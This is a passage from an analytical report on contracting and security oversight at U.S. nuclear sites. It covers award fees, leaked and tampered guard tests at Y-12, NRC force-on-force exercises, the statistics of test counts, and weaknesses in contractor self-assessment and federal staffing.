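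One explanation for the high grades is that these companies are good at their work. NNSA's reports list many achievements, and a company that did badly would probably not keep such a contract for long. But the written comments vary far more than the grades. NNSA's *Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a plutonium disposal project that had to redo faulty wall construction and fell short in engineering, quality control and management. A worker also lost a finger in an accident on the project. NNSA still rated the construction and infrastructure goal, which covers the project, "Very Good", paid 76 percent of the fee for that goal, and wrote that "no significant issues in performance existed".

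NNSA wrote that the Savannah River operator at first resisted a new security approach that matches protection to risk, and was slow to adopt it. It credited the company with later improvements, including opening a badge office off the site and supporting a reduction in guard posts. The company earned 85 percent for the goal that includes security, and the Y-12 operator earned 86 percent for the same goal. NNSA's *Consolidated Nuclear Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) praises the Y-12 operator for staying within its security budget while keeping protection highly effective, and mentions 18 short-notice tests that produced no findings.

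Apart from the tests, most of this praise is for things a field office can easily see, such as meeting a budget, opening an office or removing a post. Removing a post may well be sensible if the risk has fallen, but any loss of protection may not show up until years after the saving does. An operator that wants a good grade therefore has more reason to make such savings than to look for weaknesses nobody else has noticed.

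### Measurable targets at Savannah River

The same operator is managing the design and construction of a plant at Savannah River to make plutonium cores for warheads. NNSA offered it $32.1 million for meeting specific targets on that project in fiscal year 2025, and it earned $12.8 million. The Department of Energy's *FY2025 SRNS Fee Determination Scorecard* sets out separate fees for the operator's cleanup work for the department.

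| Work by the Savannah River operator, fiscal year 2025 | How the customer set the fee | Available | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for NNSA apart from the plutonium plant | Judgement | $33.9 million | 89% |
| Plutonium plant | Judgement | $13.7 million | 39% |
| Plutonium plant | Measurable targets | $32.1 million | 40% |
| Cleanup | Judgement | $12.2 million | 90% |
| Cleanup | Measurable targets | $22.4 million | 100% |

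The operator of the plutonium plant lost $17.1 million by submitting two large packages of costs and schedules late or not at all. Its own reports had shown the project as "green" and left out the delays, and NNSA called it negligent for this. Officials can check a measurable target, such as a deadline, without relying on the contractor's account of its progress. Deadlines also help them judge the rest of the work. The same official approved only 39 percent for the plutonium plant, where officials could compare the operator's account with missed dates, and 89 percent for the company's other NNSA work.

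The same project also supports Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning. The operator earned the full $2.4 million available under one target for removing set volumes of concrete from an existing building, while NNSA expected the wider concrete job to cost $250 million to $300 million more than the approved amount. NNSA had been raising the overrun for months before the operator admitted it in July 2025. The target was based on cubic feet removed, regardless of cost. NNSA could reflect the overrun only in the part of the fee it awarded by judgment, where it paid 60 percent of the amount available for the factor that covered the overrun.

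Measurable targets are not always demanding. Savannah River Nuclear Solutions (SRNS) met every one of its cleanup targets in 2025. The Department of Energy's *FY2024 SRNS Fee Determination Scorecard* (2024) reports that the company earned 97.2 percent of its measurable fee and 92 percent of its judged fee in fiscal 2024. At Y-12, Consolidated Nuclear Security earned all $14.28 million of its schedule fee for the new uranium plant. That project was ahead of schedule and spending less than forecast, so the contractor may have deserved the fee. But an outsider can't tell from a high score whether the contractor worked well or the government set easy targets.

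Measurable targets suit construction because the customer can usually inspect the result soon after the contractor finishes. Some security work is also easy to check. A customer can test a new sensor, count its false alarms over the next three months, and time the repair of a broken camera. The alertness of the guard who watches the screen is harder to measure, and a large bonus for fast repairs could leave the contractor with less time for it.

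### Fixed fees and contract renewal

Two official reviews have concluded that NNSA should largely stop using award fees to run its sites. One came in 2014 from a panel that Congress had set up on how the government manages nuclear weapons work. Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, led the panel. In *Prepared Statement by Co-Chairman, Admiral Richard Mies*, Mies (2016) told Congress that award fees had diverted substantial energy and resources from the work itself. The panel wanted a fixed fee that fairly repaid companies for their investment and risk, with longer contracts as the main reward for good performance.

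*Evolving the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (Barela, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reached much the same view about NNSA after more than 250 interviews. Most of the workforce and the most senior managers at the sites did not find the award fee motivating. The parent companies' boards cared about the score, which often put them at odds with those managers. Contractors and many federal officials thought the ratings were subjective and depended too much on the latest incident. The one clear benefit was that many more companies bid for the contracts. The review supported keeping award fees for complex construction projects, which fits the evidence from Savannah River.

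Interviews are weak evidence on this point, because many of the people interviewed worked for rated contractors, which would prefer a guaranteed fee. The 2014 panel called the relationship between NNSA and its contractors "dysfunctional". By 2020 the relationship had improved, according to the National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020), even though NNSA was still paying award fees, so the fees were probably not the main cause of the trouble.

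Under a fixed fee, a customer also has little to withhold after a failure that doesn't warrant ending the contract. The award fee let NNSA withhold $12.2 million from the operator of Y-12 after the break-in and still keep the plant running.

Contract renewal could replace some of that pressure. Suppose the customer pays the operator in the earlier example its usual $45 million a year as a fixed fee and offers five-year renewals. If the operator would certainly lose its next renewal after a serious breach, the breach would cost it $225 million. Cutting the yearly chance of a breach by one percentage point is then worth $2.25 million a year to the operator, compared with $1 million when only a two-year option was at stake.

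The threat of not extending a contract works only if the operator believes it. Barela and colleagues found that a new competition occupies a site's leaders for about two years, and that 70 to 120 people at each site must leave or compete for their own jobs. Very short extensions also cause problems. Defense Daily's *DoE Nuclear Weapons Agency Moving Away From One-Year Options* reported that Jill Hruby, then NNSA's administrator, called one-year extensions "incredibly destabilizing" because sites could not keep their leaders. A five-year extension is less disruptive, but it gives the customer only one chance in five years to refuse another.

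Replacing the yearly fee with contract renewal would give contractors more to lose but would not make their security easier to assess, because renewal also depends on someone judging their work. At Savannah River National Laboratory, a research laboratory with its own operator, a fee score of 94 percent came with eligibility for another year on the contract, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 25 Award Fee Determination Scorecard*. In 2019, Consolidated Nuclear Security missed a threshold of 80 percent. If NNSA had renewed every operating contract whose award-fee score met that threshold in fiscal year 2025, all eight operators would have qualified.

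NNSA has not followed the advice to abandon award fees. Jay Tilden, one of the leaders of the 2022 review, put it first on a list of reforms in February 2023 (Tilden 2023), but the agency still graded its sites for award fees in 2025. During fiscal year 2026 it added measurable "key outcomes" to its plans for both Y-12 and Savannah River, a step towards paying for specific results. In January 2026 its second-ranking official, Scott Pappano, said he was "absolutely considering contracting differently", according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Should Approach Contracting Differently, Pappano Says*. Pappano also said he liked at least some features of the current operating contracts.

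The best-supported arrangement for guarding is to reimburse the contractor's costs, pay a mostly fixed fee, and set firm rules on posts, training and working hours. The customer can still make large deductions for failures it can prove, such as falsified training records, and pay for measurable results on separate projects such as installing sensors. It should avoid paying the contractor a share of any savings on guards. The evidence for this combination is indirect, since no customer appears to have compared fee designs on similar guard forces. The new federal preference for fixed prices will make this arrangement harder to adopt.

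## Testing guards and keeping the tests secret

A customer that pays its guard company a mostly fixed fee still needs to know whether the guards could stop an attack. Real attacks are too rare to show this, so the customer has to rely on tests. Most of these tests work only if the guards do not know what is coming, but the company that employs the guards often helps prepare them.

### From written tests to mock attacks

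Written tests, the cheapest kind, show whether guards know the rules, such as when they may use deadly force. At Y-12, a well-chosen question might have exposed the guard officials' mistake about movable cameras before the 2012 break-in. But a guard who knows the rules may still silence an alarm without checking what set it off.

Equipment checks cost a little more. A tester walks or crawls through a sensor zone to see whether the alarm sounds, and staff can repeat this hundreds of times. The tester has to try every function, which Y-12's testers failed to do. The Department of Energy's *Protective Force Inspectors Guide* (2005) also describes "limited scope" tests of a single skill, procedure or device. Evaluators can interrupt them to collect data. These small tests do not show whether the parts of the defence work together.

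Covert tests show how guards behave on an ordinary day, because the guards do not know they are being tested. An investigator who tries to carry a hidden knife through a checkpoint learns whether the guard is paying attention, which an announced test cannot reveal. Safety limits how far covert testing can go. Guards at a weapons plant carry live ammunition, so a surprise mock raid could kill people.

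Computer simulation lets analysts run the same battle many times. Y-12 used a program called the Joint Conflict and Tactical Simulation to predict how its guards would fare against various attacks, and then staged a few of those attacks to check the predictions. The accuracy of a simulation depends on its assumptions, such as how quickly guards leave their posts.

A force-on-force exercise is the most realistic and most expensive test. A trained team attacks the site while guards defend it. Both sides carry weapons fitted with lasers and wear sensors that register hits. Referees, called controllers, follow the players, and a second guard force with live ammunition protects the site in case of a real attack. Live tests at Y-12 cost $50,000 to $85,000 each, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004).

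Live exercises can uncover weaknesses that a tour of the site would miss. For GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2006), auditors watched exercises at a plant whose security looked impressive and resembled that of other plants. The mock attackers entered the protected area in all three scenarios and reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether the guards had already "killed" them. The owner then made security improvements that it said cost $37 million, and the plant passed a second inspection.

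The same visits showed the limits of these exercises. At this plant the controllers were employees who had volunteered and had no security background, which contributed to the unclear results. An exercise stops when the guards win, so guards who beat the attackers at the fence never have to show how they would fight inside. The attackers can use only the weapons and tactics in the "design basis threat", the official description of the attack that a site must be able to defeat. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised that description for power plants in 2003, its commissioners left out two weapons that its threat analysts thought attackers could plausibly use.

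### The June 2003 exercise at Y-12

On 26 June 2003, Y-12 staged four mock attacks to gather realistic data for its security plan. Simulations had predicted that the guards, who worked for Wackenhut, would decisively lose two of the four, but they won all four. The government's site manager became suspicious, started an inquiry and asked the Inspector General for help.

The inspectors found that two guards due to take part had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both said this had not affected their actions or the directions they gave to others. But certain events in each simulation identified which attack was under way, so someone who had watched could recognise the attackers' plan early. A simulation expert at Sandia National Laboratories told the inspectors that watching beforehand would give away too much. The inspectors also heard that, after the first attack,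 the order of the other three had spread among lower-ranking guards.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General concluded that the results were unreliable. The guards may have been better than the computer predicted, but the leak made it impossible to tell. A win that depends on leaked information can do lasting damage, because planners who trust it may change an accurate simulation.

The inspectors then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors at Oak Ridge. Several said that managers had been leaking test plans since the mid-1980s, including which building and wall the attackers would approach, what their target was, and whether they would create a diversion. Guards reportedly learned all this, and the exact number of attackers, about three weeks before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001.

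Others said guards had taken the batteries out of their laser gear or put them in backwards, or had covered the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline, so that the attackers' shots did not register. According to other accounts, managers replaced weaker guards with better ones for the day and kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby. They also had trucks parked where defenders could use them as cover, and sent a guard to follow the attackers as they toured the site to prepare.

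No documents supported or refuted the testimony. Two Wackenhut employees whom witnesses had named denied leaking anything. They said that the company focused its training on the most vulnerable places, which the tests also targeted, so a guard might mistake ordinary training for a tip-off. That could explain some of the stories but not the missing batteries. One of the two men said that guards had tampered with the gear years earlier, and that a guard was caught doing it and corrective action followed. A Wackenhut official had also admitted the use of standby guards. The evidence of tampering and of standby guards is therefore fairly strong, but the claim that leaks went on for nearly two decades rests on the memories of several people whom the inspectors found credible.

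Several companies held the guard contract over that period, so the problem was not limited to one firm. Replacing the contractor may change little if the same people stay. When WSI lost its contract in 2012, B&W Y-12 offered to rehire all of WSI's guards, and nearly all accepted, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

### The written test in the patrol car

A month after the 2012 break-in, the Department of Energy sent its own inspectors to examine Y-12's guards. At about 11 p.m. on 29 August, an inspector found a copy of a written test, with the answers, in the patrol vehicle of the WSI supervisor escorting him. A sample of guards was due to take the test the next day. The inspectors suspended testing and rewrote the questions.

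The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traced how the test leaked. The Department's inspection office had emailed it, encrypted, to B&W Y-12, the operating contractor, and to NNSA's local office to check that the questions suited the site. The recipients were "trusted agents", people who help to prepare a test and promise to keep it secret. Someone at B&W Y-12 forwarded it to a WSI manager who was not a trusted agent, and he sent it to two officers. One of them mentioned the questions at a daily meeting and emailed them to the shift captains, who passed them on to lower-ranking staff.

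WSI staff all said they thought the document was a study aid and had not meant to cheat. The Inspector General had no direct evidence against this but doubted it because the first page was clearly marked as a test. The officer who emailed the questions to the captains had also warned them that it would not be a good idea for a guard "to have these in hand during an audit". A copy of that email without the warning later turned up in the company's official response. The officer said he had considered deleting the warning, decided against it and then printed the wrong version by mistake. WSI dismissed him.

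A senior B&W official told the investigators he had handled test material the same way at another high-security site, which the Center for Public Integrity identified as Pantex, so tests there may have leaked without anyone finding out.

### Taking the test out of the contractor's hands

In both cases the company being tested helped prepare the test and stood to gain from a good result. Wackenhut's staff helped plan in detail the exercises in which its guards fought, and its award fee depended partly on how well it protected the site. In 2012, B&W Y-12 had recently received a notice threatening its contract, and its fee also depended partly on security. The investigators did not show that anyone leaked a test to protect a fee. But paying a contractor for winning exercises gives it reason to work on winning them, which can draw effort away from guarding well, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's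 model.

NNSA blamed the 2012 leak on a contractor official who had abused his position as a trusted agent. The Inspector General accepted that but asked why a contractor had been reviewing the questions at all. The federal security official at Y-12 had received the test but thought that commenting on it was not his job. The Department's inspectors said that federal staff at many sites lacked the knowledge to do so. NNSA's explanation accounts for how the test spread, but a stricter promise of secrecy would still leave the contractor reviewing its own test.

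After the 2003 case, the Inspector General called for "firewalls" between the people who plan a test and those who take it. In a simple version, federal staff choose the scenarios and keep the guard company's planners away from its guards until the test ends. After the standby guards were discovered, Wackenhut introduced another safeguard, a "snapshot" of where every guard is at a given moment. The exercise starts from those positions, so managers cannot bring in their best people unless they know when the snapshot will happen.

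Technical safeguards also help. In 2000 Oak Ridge bought laser gear that could reconstruct what each player did and so reveal some kinds of tampering, but the site had not used this feature in either of the two tests the inspectors reviewed. Reconstruction would not detect mud on a sensor, so a controller should also fire a test shot at each player's gear before and after the exercise. For written tests, the Department's inspectors began using emails that recipients could not forward, and they checked at least one test with site staff in person.

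The customer can also make leaks less valuable. If inspectors draw 30 questions at random from a bank of 1,000, a guard who has seen the whole bank still has to learn the rules to pass. Mock attacks could work in a similar way, since the Department's inspectors already choose from a catalogue of approved scenarios for each site. If they picked one on the morning of the exercise, guards who had seen the catalogue would know only the range of attacks to prepare for.

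### Who should play the attackers

Independent attackers are another remedy, but the NRC's experience shows that they are hard to find. Before September 2001, the mock attackers at nuclear power plants were often guards from the same plant or from others, and some attacked poorly. In December 2003 the commissioners decided that the industry should recruit and train a standing team. In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, hired Wackenhut to provide the team, although Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear power plants.

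POGO called this a "blatant conflict of interest" because Wackenhut's attackers might go easy on the company's own guards or be harder on a competitor's. An NRC manager had the same worry when he heard the news. NRC (2004) replied that its own staff designed, ran and judged the exercises, and would notice attackers who were not trying. The industry also promised that the attackers' manager would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, that the team would include guards from rival companies, and that nobody would attack the plant where he or she normally worked.

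Two years later, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) judged these steps reasonable, and the office's staff saw no sign of cheating at three exercises. The report also concluded that nobody could guarantee complete separation between the attackers and the guards. The promises were voluntary, so the NRC could not enforce them. In March 2006 the manager who was supposed to keep the two sides apart moved to another job within Wackenhut. The investigators also learned that a power company's employee, on loan to the Nuclear Energy Institute, may have passed on the date of an exercise at one of that company's plants.

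In June 2003 the Department of Energy offered in writing to supply the attackers for the NRC's tests, but NRC staff left the offer out of the paper that the commissioners voted on. If the NRC had accepted, the attackers would probably still have come from a Wackenhut subsidiary, though one that guarded no power plants. Few companies have people with the right training, so a customer that wants independent attackers may have to employ them itself or borrow them from the military.

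### How the reactor exercises work now

Congress requires the NRC to evaluate the guards at nuclear power plants at least every three years, using mock attacks. The law also requires the agency to reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the results, but the agency decides what measures are necessary.

The NRC spreads each inspection over several weeks. In the first week, inspectors tour the plant, study its defences and play out attacks on a tabletop. They then write scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with advice from serving members of the military's Special Operations Command. The attackers turn these into a detailed plan. Selected plant staff receive the plan to prepare the controllers, so the system still relies on these trusted agents to keep it secret. They have two weeks to object to anything unrealistic, and the exercise takes place the following week. Two industry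 teams supply the attackers, one managed by the Nuclear Energy Institute and the other by the power companies Entergy and NextEra.

In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises at 17 power plants and one fuel plant, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. It rated 30 of them effective and two ineffective. In the other, the guards lost some equipment but saved enough to prevent a disaster. The NRC rated eight exercises ineffective from 2018 through 2025, and never more than two in a year. Plants did much worse in the 1990s. Of the 57 that the NRC had tested by 1998, 27 failed, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman 2026), a critique by a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

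The NRC is now handing most of this work to the plants. The commissioners decided in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) that the agency will run one exercise at each plant during the current cycle, which ends in 2028, and observe another that the plant runs. Plants may write the scenarios for the NRC's exercise, subject to its approval. After that cycle, the NRC will only observe one exercise that the plant runs, and it plans to stop providing the laser gear and the mock attackers.

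Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, defended the change in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He argued that plant staff know their buildings better than inspectors do, so involving them will make the attacks more realistic. The agency will also stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective", a practice he said had made both sides care more about winning than learning. His argument has some merit, because a contractor with less to lose has less reason to cheat. But the stakes were already low, since every ineffective exercise from 2018 through 2025 led only to a "green" finding, the NRC's mildest.

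The case against letting plants test themselves is stronger. The NRC's staff named three protections against conflicts of interest in the agency's exercises: independent attackers, standard laser gear and scenarios that the agency writes. None of them applies when the agency only observes a plant's exercise. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the staff had asked to keep the NRC's exercises and run two at each inspection, because a single exercise can end quickly or test only one line of attack. They also reported that exercises still reveal weaknesses that do not show up in a plant's written plans. Lyman points out that the industry proposed a similar system of self-testing before September 2001, and doubts that the new one is legal.

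Letting plant staff help with scenarios is defensible as long as the NRC chooses the target and someone else supplies the attackers. Giving the plant control of all three would recreate the conditions at Oak Ridge, and the plant would have a stronger motive, since a poor result can cost its owner millions of dollars in improvements. Each plant will face one exercise of each kind in the current cycle, so the NRC can compare the results. If guards win far more often in the exercises their employers run, the NRC will have reason to reconsider. Without the labels, though, it will need another way to record who won.

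### How many tests are enough

Even an honest test gives limited information if the customer runs it only a few times. In GAO's covert tests of federal buildings, guards found the prohibited item in 14 of 27 attempts, or 52 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 34 to 69 percent, so the guards' true detection rate could have been about one in three or two in three. The earlier result of 18 in 53, or 34 percent, has an interval of about 23 to 47 percent. The two ranges overlap, and the apparent improvement could be luck.

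The NRC's exercises leave similar doubt. Two failures in 33 is 6 percent, but the interval runs from about 2 to 20 percent.

Proving that failures are rare takes many more tests. If guards fail a fraction *p* of tests, the chance that they pass *n* in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, the customer needs enough passes in a row to bring that chance under 5 percent. For a failure rate of 5 percent, that takes 59 tests, because 0.95⁵⁸ is just over 0.05 and 0.95⁵⁹ is just under it. The table uses the cost of a live test at Y-12 in 2004.

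| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed in a row | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 | $0.7–1.2 million |
| 10% or more | 29 | $1.5–2.5 million |
| 5% or more | 59 | $3–5 million |
| 1% or more | 299 | $15–25 million |

If the guards lose one test, the customer needs 93 tests in total, with no second loss, to have the same confidence that the guards would lose less than 5 percent of the time. A nuclear plant that holds one exercise every three years would need more than 170 years to complete 59 exercises.

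A few live exercises can still expose a very bad force, but they cannot show that a force is excellent. Guards who would lose half of all attacks have an 88 percent chance of losing at least one of three exercises, while guards who would lose 5 percent have a 14 percent chance. Three straight wins rule out only failure rates above 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

It makes sense to test each step of a defence cheaply and often, and to use live exercises to check that the steps work together. Suppose, with invented prices, that a sensor test costs $500 and a timed drill, in which a guard must identify an alarm and reach its location, costs $1,000. A customer could run 299 sensor tests, 59 drills and three live exercises at $85,000 each for about $460,000, less than a sixth of the lowest price for 59 live tests. If every sensor test and drill succeeded, the customer could be confident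 that sensors fail less than 1 percent of the time and guards' responses less than 5 percent.

Those numbers would not measure whether the guards could win the fight once they arrived. The customer has to rely on simulation for that, using the measured response times and checking the predictions against the three exercises. A leak of one exercise would spoil a third of the evidence for checking the simulation, so the customer should spend more on keeping those three secret than on adding a fourth.

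The small tests also need to cover different shifts, posts and weather, because the customer would learn little about the guards on duty at four in the morning from 59 drills with the same alert team. The customer should run some of the tests covertly. The Peach Bottom guards who slept on duty might still have done well in an exercise announced weeks ahead.

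## Overseeing the contractor between tests

Months or years can pass between live exercises, and in that time cameras break and guards grow careless. The customer hears about most of these problems second-hand. At the Department of Energy's sites, the contractor is supposed to find its own failings first. The government's field office checks the contractor, headquarters checks the field office, and outside auditors occasionally check as well.

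### Who checks whom

GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026), the August review of cleanup sites, lists six parts that the contractor's assurance system must have. The contractor has to check that the system works, assess its own riskiest work, and keep a record of problems ranked by seriousness. It must also report promptly to the contracting officer, learn from its mistakes, and measure itself against other companies. The Department approves a written description of the system, but the contractor decides how to run it.

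The field office's staff inspect the work themselves and review the contractor's reports. The Department expects them to check less often where the contractor's system is strong and more often where it is weak. At nuclear facilities, they must do some of their own checks however good the system is.

At headquarters, the office that runs a programme supervises the programme's field offices. DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments, a separate inspectorate, neither runs sites nor makes policy. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 Year-End Report* lists separate offices for national security, safety, cyber security and enforcement. The Inspector General and GAO choose subjects to audit across the whole Department. The Secretary of Energy must certify to Congress that sites with key quantities of weapons-usable material meet the Department's security standards, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2017). The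 Secretary has to rely on reports from lower levels to make this certification.

### One fault from discovery to closure

When a guard notices that a camera still sends a picture but no longer flags movement, the fault may go unrecorded. At the Los Alamos cleanup project, a 2023 review commissioned by the contractor found that staff were reluctant to record problems and that managers pressed them to rank problems as minor. The field office can find unrecorded faults by asking guards on several shifts what is broken and comparing their answers with the contractor's list.

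The contractor then ranks the fault, and it has a reason to rank it low because a high rank brings more analysis and more attention from the government. The DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments' *Independent Assessment of U.S. Department of Energy Contractors' Management of Safety Issues* (2024) examined how contractors handled safety problems from 2019 to 2023. According to GAO's account of it, four contractors had filed hundreds of breaches of nuclear safety requirements as suggestions, lessons learned or optional improvements, and then acted on them late or not at all. A field office that reviews only the top-ranked problems will miss these breaches.

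Next, the contractor should work out why the camera failed and why nobody noticed sooner, because a poor diagnosis leads to the wrong remedy. When guards at federal buildings missed a mock explosive in covert tests, some security companies retrained their guards in explosives detection, but others gave them a course on searching sensitive areas of the body. GAO reported that the Federal Protective Service had generally let the companies choose. Since August 2023 the service has had to approve each company's plan.

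After a technician repairs a faulty camera, the contractor should close the finding only once someone has walked through the zone and the camera has flagged the movement. At Hanford, the cleanup contractor reviewed 33 of its findings from the two most serious ranks and concluded that it had improperly closed and poorly documented 13 of them, or 39 percent. If the sample was random, the rate among all findings in those ranks was probably between 25 and 56 percent. The contractor discovered the problem itself, which is a point in favour of its system, but only after it had closed the findings.

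Some months after a fault is fixed, someone should check whether it has come back. At the Idaho cleanup site, workers broke radiation safety rules in 15 separate events over eight months before the contractor identified a trend. An Idaho official told GAO that the system could be called effective because it exposed the trend, or ineffective because it took 15 events to do so.

For the broken camera, a sensible division of the checking would be:

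| Who checks | What to check |
|---|---|
| Contractor | Why the function failed, whether it now works, and whether other cameras have the same fault |
| Field office | Whether the rank is right, whether the repair passes a walk test, and what all the open faults together leave uncovered |
| Headquarters programme office | Whether other sites have the same fault, and whether the field office did its checks |
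| Office of Enterprise Assessments | Whether the equipment and guards perform as the records claim, using its own tests |
| Inspector General and GAO | Whether the rules, staffing and fees allow such faults to last |

### Y-12 before the break-in

These checks add little if everyone works from the same report. From at least 2010 until the 2012 break-in, Y-12's federal office sent headquarters quarterly reports that described the guards and security equipment as performing well. Senior officials told the DOE Office of Inspector General that the reports were based on the contractors' self-assessments. NNSA then used the reports to rate the contractors and gave them high ratings, so the ratings were also based on what the contractors said about themselves.

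NNSA had also reviewed the operator's assurance system and concluded in June 2011 that it fully met expectations, though the reviewers recommended that the operator make more use of its monitoring to improve operations. Applying that advice to its repair backlog might have removed a major cause of the break-in, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration Contractor Governance* (2013).

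Federal staff at the site knew about the backlog from the daily list of broken equipment, but nobody assessed the outages together. A dead camera may be tolerable if a patrol passes every hour and the nearest sensor is reliable. If managers have cut the patrol and the sensor keeps giving false alarms, the dead camera leaves a gap. Staff can see that gap only by marking the day's outages and patrol routes on one map.

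Federal officials told the inspectors that they had not pressed for repairs because, under the assurance system, they "could no longer intervene". One said he had instructions to report only on whether the contractors accomplished the mission, not on how they did their work. This was more hands-off than NNSA's stated approach, which was to keep detailed federal oversight of nuclear and other high-hazard work. Headquarters had evidently not made that clear to the people at the site.

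The Department's headquarters inspectors had visited in May 2012, and NNSA later pointed out that they had found a high probability of detecting intruders. The Inspector General did not dispute this but noted that the inspectors had reviewed only the alarm system. The inspectors were right about the alarms, which went off on the night of the break-in, but they had not reviewed how the guards would respond.

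An NNSA task force concluded afterwards that the agency had relied "overwhelmingly upon Federal staff simply reviewing contractor-provided data". An example with invented numbers shows how this can weaken oversight. Suppose the contractor, the field office and headquarters would each miss 30 percent of serious faults when inspecting the site themselves. If all three inspect independently, only 2.7 percent of these faults escape all of them (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the field office and headquarters only read the contractor's report, the government misses 30 percent. If the field office inspects a tenth of the site itself and headquarters still only reads the report, the government misses about 28 percent.

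### The reviews of 2013 and 2026

The Inspector General's 2013 review covered sites beyond Y-12 and found that the assurance systems NNSA had required since July 2007 were still not fully working. Federal officials at the sites described their approach as "eyes on, hands off". At Sandia, managers had carried out 240 safety self-assessments since 2006, and only three had identified a significant problem, while outside reviewers kept finding serious and repeated ones. The inspectors blamed poor tools and training and did not accuse the managers of hiding anything. They found no material problems with the system at the Nevada site, so such systems can work.

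The inspectors suggested that NNSA spell out who was responsible for what, improve communication with senior managers, and link the measures in assurance systems to those that determine the fee. NNSA generally agreed.

GAO found similar weaknesses in 2026 at the Department's cleanup office, which had rated the Hanford and Idaho contractors' systems effective without defining "effective". A safety board that monitors the Department's nuclear sites had criticised the lack of criteria in 2022, and the Department had agreed to write some. In January 2026, officials at the cleanup office's headquarters knew of no concrete steps to do so.

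Headquarters officials also did not know about Idaho's 15 radiation events, although the field office said it had sent headquarters a report that included them. Headquarters tracked 64 problems across all its sites in 2024 and 2025, none of them at Idaho. The Hanford contractor alone recorded 2,734 problems in fiscal year 2024. Headquarters cannot follow thousands of minor faults, but its officials could not explain how they had chosen the 64.

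GAO also found no consequences for contractors with weak assurance systems. At Los Alamos, a breakdown in training in 2023 left workers unqualified to handle nuclear material and delayed waste disposal by 90 days. Yet the Department's fee documents for that year listed better participation in the assurance system as a strength. GAO recommended defining effectiveness, standardising the data, inspecting the field offices and writing consequences into contracts, and the Department accepted all four recommendations. GAO did not choose the three sites to be representative, so its findings show how oversight can fail but not how often it does.

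### Too few people to look

The cleanup office expects to rely more on contractors' systems because it has fewer staff to do its own checking. Its federal workforce fell by a third, from 1,272 to 856, between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). Fourteen of its nuclear engineers left in 2025, and 19 remained. Federal staff at Hanford, where about 13,000 people work, fell from 305 to 209 in a year, The Spokesman-Review reported. At the underground waste repository in Carlsbad, New Mexico, all four jobs overseeing facility safety were vacant, according to NOTUS.

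GAO calculated the cleanup office's 45 percent vacancy rate from the number of staff the office said in 2023 that it needed. The office has since proposed a total of 950 staff, according to the American Nuclear Society article *GAO* (2026). With the same 856 people, about 10 percent of those 950 jobs would have been vacant.

NNSA's losses were smaller but affected security directly. In the year from January 2025, it hired 35 people while 256 left, and Y-12's field office lost about 15 percent of its staff, according to Bureaucracy Times. Officials told GAO that the reductions had forced them to scale back oversight of nuclear material security. They hope that technology, including AI, will partly make up for the lost staff, but the rules for classified work limit its use. During the government shutdown in October 2025, NNSA furloughed about 1,400 federal employees and kept fewer than 400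 at work. A furlough suspends most of the government's own checks while the site still needs guarding.

GAO's evidence on security comes from officials describing their own work, and GAO has not linked the cuts to any breach. More staff would not have been enough at Y-12 in 2012, because officials there saw the problem but believed they could not act. But the cuts make independent inspection harder, and outside auditors can't fill the gap. According to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2024), the DOE Office of Inspector General had enough money to cover each of the Department's 419 programmes about once every 20 years.

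### The post-tracking system

The Federal Protective Service tried to solve a similar shortage with the Post Tracking System, which it deployed in 2018. Guards would sign in on a tablet, and the system would confirm who they were, check their training and clearance, and record their hours for billing.

In an April 2022 test the system failed 782 of 1,487 required tasks, or 53 percent. It could not reliably record when a guard left a post or alert officials that a post was empty. Staff had to copy data into it by hand from other databases, and copying errors sometimes marked qualified guards as unqualified. Guards queued to sign in at shift changes and often gave up, since paper remained the official record. The Service had spent about $27 million on the system by 2024. Its officials could not use the system to identify the guards on duty during GAO's covert tests. They told GAO that they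 had since fixed most of the faults but supplied no documents to support this.

The Service had a cheaper source of information in the staff of the Social Security Administration and the tax service, who work in these buildings and can see when nobody is at the door. The Service's officials acknowledged that these staff might learn of an empty post before the Service did, yet managers at the tax service often heard about one weeks later. A phone line from each building would give the Service reports that do not depend on the guard company or a tablet, though they would not show whether the guard at the door had the right training.

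### Guards who report problems

Other guards are the people most likely to know that a colleague sleeps on duty, and they depend on the contractor for their jobs. The Department of Energy's rule on retaliation, 10 CFR Part 708, lets employees of the department's contractors file a complaint if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger or a breach of the law. The employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

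A broader federal law, 41 U.S.C. 4712, covers contractors' employees at civilian agencies, and their complaints go to the agency's inspector general. It protects those who report serious wrongdoing to Congress, auditors, the officials who oversee the contract, or managers responsible for investigating it, but the list does not include journalists. At Peach Bottom, the regulator did not fix the problem after an earlier warning, and action followed only after the film was shown on television. A guard in a similar position today might therefore have more legal protection when reporting to the regulator than when going to the press, even though the regulator might be less likely to act.

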